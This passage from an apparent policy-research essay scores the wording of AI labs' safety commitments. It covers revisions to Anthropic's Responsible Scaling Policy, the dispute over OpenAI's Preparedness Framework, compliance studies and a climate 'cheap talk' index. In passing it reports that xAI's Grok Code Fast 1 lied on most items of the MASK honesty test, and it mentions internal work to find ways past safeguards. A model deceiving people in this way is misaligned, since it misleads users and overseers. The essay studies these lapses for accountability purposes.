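Version 3.0 also added duties. Under version 2.2, Anthropic "anticipated" publishing updates at least every 6 to 12 months, in addition to summaries when it released a model. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains its models' dangers and why it thinks the benefits justify them. This promise scores 14 out of 14 on the scheme because it has a fixed interval and anyone can check whether a report has appeared. Anthropic published an initial report with version 3.0 and followed it with *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

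Other duties depend on the company's judgment. If a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and comment publicly. Anthropic's leadership decides whether the model counts as highly capable and, for the most part, whether the redactions count as significant. Version 3.2 somewhat strengthened the review requirement by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

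So the policy became stricter about reporting and looser about stopping. It is better to record that one commitment strengthened and the other weakened, because averaging the two would wrongly suggest that little changed. A report can help outsiders see a danger, and may lead someone to act on it, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways past Anthropic's safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed early, on October 6, 2026.

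Anthropic calls only the delay clause a commitment, but this goal is easier to check. One success is limited evidence, since the company chose the goal and judged the result. Even so, a coder who discarded everything labelled "non-binding" would miss some of the most precise language in the policy.

### The company's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic mainly argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The company also says that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, that the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements. It cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most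 capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and pushed for the new one, gave another reason. The Midas Project quotes him as saying that the old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, this is a serious objection to treating stronger wording as safer, since a strict rule can distort the tests that trigger it. But version 3.0 has the same weakness, because Anthropic still decides whether its model is highly capable and still has a commercial reason to say it isn't.

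In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The Midas Project notes that researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

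The timing gives this criticism some support. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced for relevant models in May 2025, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, but would not by itself have forced a pause. The timing fits the critics' view that companies drop rules when the rules start to constrain them, but it also fits Anthropic's view that the thresholds had become too vague to use.

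An earlier, smaller episode is easier to interpret. Version 1.0 required evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months in version 2.0. It gave the plausible reason that more time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. Because the original deadline was precise, Anthropic could identify a breach of three days, and anyone reading the next version could see that it had relaxed the rule.

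### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The coding scheme assumes that readers can agree on what a clause means, but they couldn't when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of Anthropic's policy.

According to The Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards were meant to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording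 was not ambiguous. The Midas Project is one of OpenAI's accusers, so a researcher should read the framework before adopting that group's account.

The two sides would fill in the trigger field differently:

- Critics: High capability in cybersecurity.
- OpenAI: High capability in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy.

OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading of the clause, the safeguards therefore depend on a finding the company can't reliably make. The clause might never apply, even though it would still contain a strong verb and a specific action.

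A researcher can test a claim of ambiguity by showing the clause to ten people who haven't followed the dispute and asking whether the safeguards apply to a model with High cybersecurity capability and unknown autonomy. If nine say yes, OpenAI's reading is unusual, though it could still be sincere. If the group splits evenly, the wording is ambiguous, and the study should report its results under both readings. The researcher can also check earlier documents, because a company's narrow interpretation is more convincing if the company published it before it had a model that the broader one would have restricted.

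A person with the authority to interpret a clause can in effect waive it. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would follow the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. In version 3.0, the officer still interprets the policy, but Anthropic dropped the stated aim of clarifying the wording. The Midas Project notes that no independent body could settle the dispute over OpenAI's framework before the model's release.

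More precise wording helps outsiders notice a possible breach, but it doesn't prevent one. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. This was clearly over the limit, so xAI argued that the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding. According to The Midas Project, the written rule had no such exception.

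### Studies that check promises against evidence

Scoring clauses shows what companies promised, and other studies have looked for evidence that they kept those promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments first made to the Biden administration in 2023. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

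The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17% on the three indicators for this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence of conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate documentation, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. An average of 17% across three indicators and 16 companies is about 8 passes out of 48. If companies had met half of the other 40 without publishing evidence, the true figure would be 58%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information. Their result is good evidence that the public can't check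 most of the security promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them.

The study also shows that vague promises are hard to check. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Almost any company could produce a document to support that claim, and little evidence could disprove it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

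Stelling and colleagues assessed the promises themselves by scoring 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 54%.

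The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the comparison industries have had decades to develop their rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The weakest fields in the coding scheme were often the verb and the trigger. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's 34% score does not apply to the current text.

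OpenAI ranked first in the White House study and Anthropic in the framework study. These results are compatible because a company can document its conduct well and still write a vague framework, so neither ranking can substitute for the other.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index combines both kinds of evidence. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, although the reviewers named it among the four companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. A company can have the best policy in its industry and still have softened it, because the grade describes the company's current level rather than how its policy has changed.

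Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises open models. Mistral releases its model weights, so its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for some duties, because a company can't promise to monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own computers. But Mistral still decides what to train and whether to release it, so it could set limits on both. The objection also has little bearing on the finding about weakened or dropped pause promises, because Mistral wasn't one of the four companies concerned.

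### Specific language and cheap talk in climate reports

Researchers on corporate climate reports have gone further in testing whether the wording of promises predicts behaviour. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke used ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on climate-change text, to study "cheap talk", the economic term for communication that costs the speaker nothing and binds nobody.

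In a 2022 study, they examined companies that had endorsed a voluntary set of recommendations for disclosing climate risks. They concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk, and that companies chose to disclose the less important information. In a 2024 study, they trained versions of the model to find paragraphs about climate, then to identify commitments and actions, and then to separate specific paragraphs from vague ones. Their cheap talk index is a simple ratio:

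cheap talk index = vague commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

If a report has 20 commitment paragraphs and 12 are vague, the index is 60%. Researchers calculated it for the annual reports of large listed companies. Companies with higher scores tended to have faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. Scores also tended to be higher among companies that supported the voluntary disclosure initiative, and lower among those that investors had targeted for direct engagement.

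Two parts of this method would work well for AI companies: separating commitments from other mentions of a subject before measuring anything, and comparing the wording with something outside the text. For example, a researcher could score the 30 indicators from the White House study for specificity and see whether companies documented the specific ones more often.

The climate result doesn't carry over to AI companies. Climate researchers can compare many companies' emissions in tonnes, whereas only about a dozen AI companies have safety frameworks and there is no agreed measure of how safely they behave. Even for climate, the link between vague language and rising emissions is only a correlation. A company whose emissions are rising may write vaguely because it has little good news to report.

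The index can also fall when a company has promised nothing new, which is a problem for studies of change. If the company in the example deleted 6 of its vague paragraphs, its index would fall from 60% to 43% (6 of 14). ClimateBERT would need new training examples to work on AI policies, and because a specific sentence can contain a specific exception, the researcher would have to decide whether precise permission to go ahead counts as a precise commitment.

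### When a company does more than it promised

A company can also act more cautiously after weakening its written commitments. On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic weakened its pause commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic postponed this stage by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

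Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A classifier for stance on pauses would reasonably label the essay "against", even though the essay announces something many people would call a pause.

The delay has dates, so it is easier to check than a statement of values. But outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November, because companies rarely publish their training schedules. How much the company gave up is also unclear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or valued the reputation for caution.

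*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week wait will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. It doesn't measure whether the model will be more secure or better aligned, which was the company's stated reason for waiting, so the wait could achieve its purpose and still barely slow the field.

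Amodei also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the clause and finds it hopelessly inadequate. On the coding scheme it does fairly well:

- Actor, action, verb and deadline: 2 points each. Anthropic "will not" use the model in a specified way for 14 days.
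- Trigger: 1 point. Anthropic judges whether a model advances the frontier.
- Verification and waiver: 0 points each. The clause names no one to check it, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, so it can presumably end it at will.

The total is 9, one point more than the delay clause in version 3.0. But the scheme measures how clearly a promise binds, not how much it would achieve. Lifland expects that keeping to the 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that doing so would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures refer to different milestones and both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

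The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a setback for safety when no rule clearly forces it to, but it doesn't restore the old promise. Amodei wrote that the company hopes to formalise such steps over time. Until then, it could decide differently about the next model without breaking any commitment to delay.

### Why the wording still matters

Policy wording is worth studying even if companies can behave better or worse than their policies, because courts, employees and competitors respond to the wording.

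The legal effect of a wording change depends on which document the law covers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Changing "will" to "may" in such a framework could therefore remove a legal duty. But Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy. The Midas Project describes this framework as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. The weakening of the voluntary policy may therefore have had little direct legal effect under SB 53. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in whatever document it covers.

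The effect on expectations is probably larger. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests because it had to comply with its own ASL-3 rules, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This is the company's own account, and the others might have acted anyway. But if it is even partly right, other companies could copy a weaker policy too. An employee who wants to stop a training run is also in a stronger position if a written rule requires it than if the policy leaves the decision to management.

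A weakened clause is therefore worth reporting even when the company's conduct hasn't changed. The same argument gives little support to counting safety words, because an employee can't hold a manager to the number of times a policy mentions safety.
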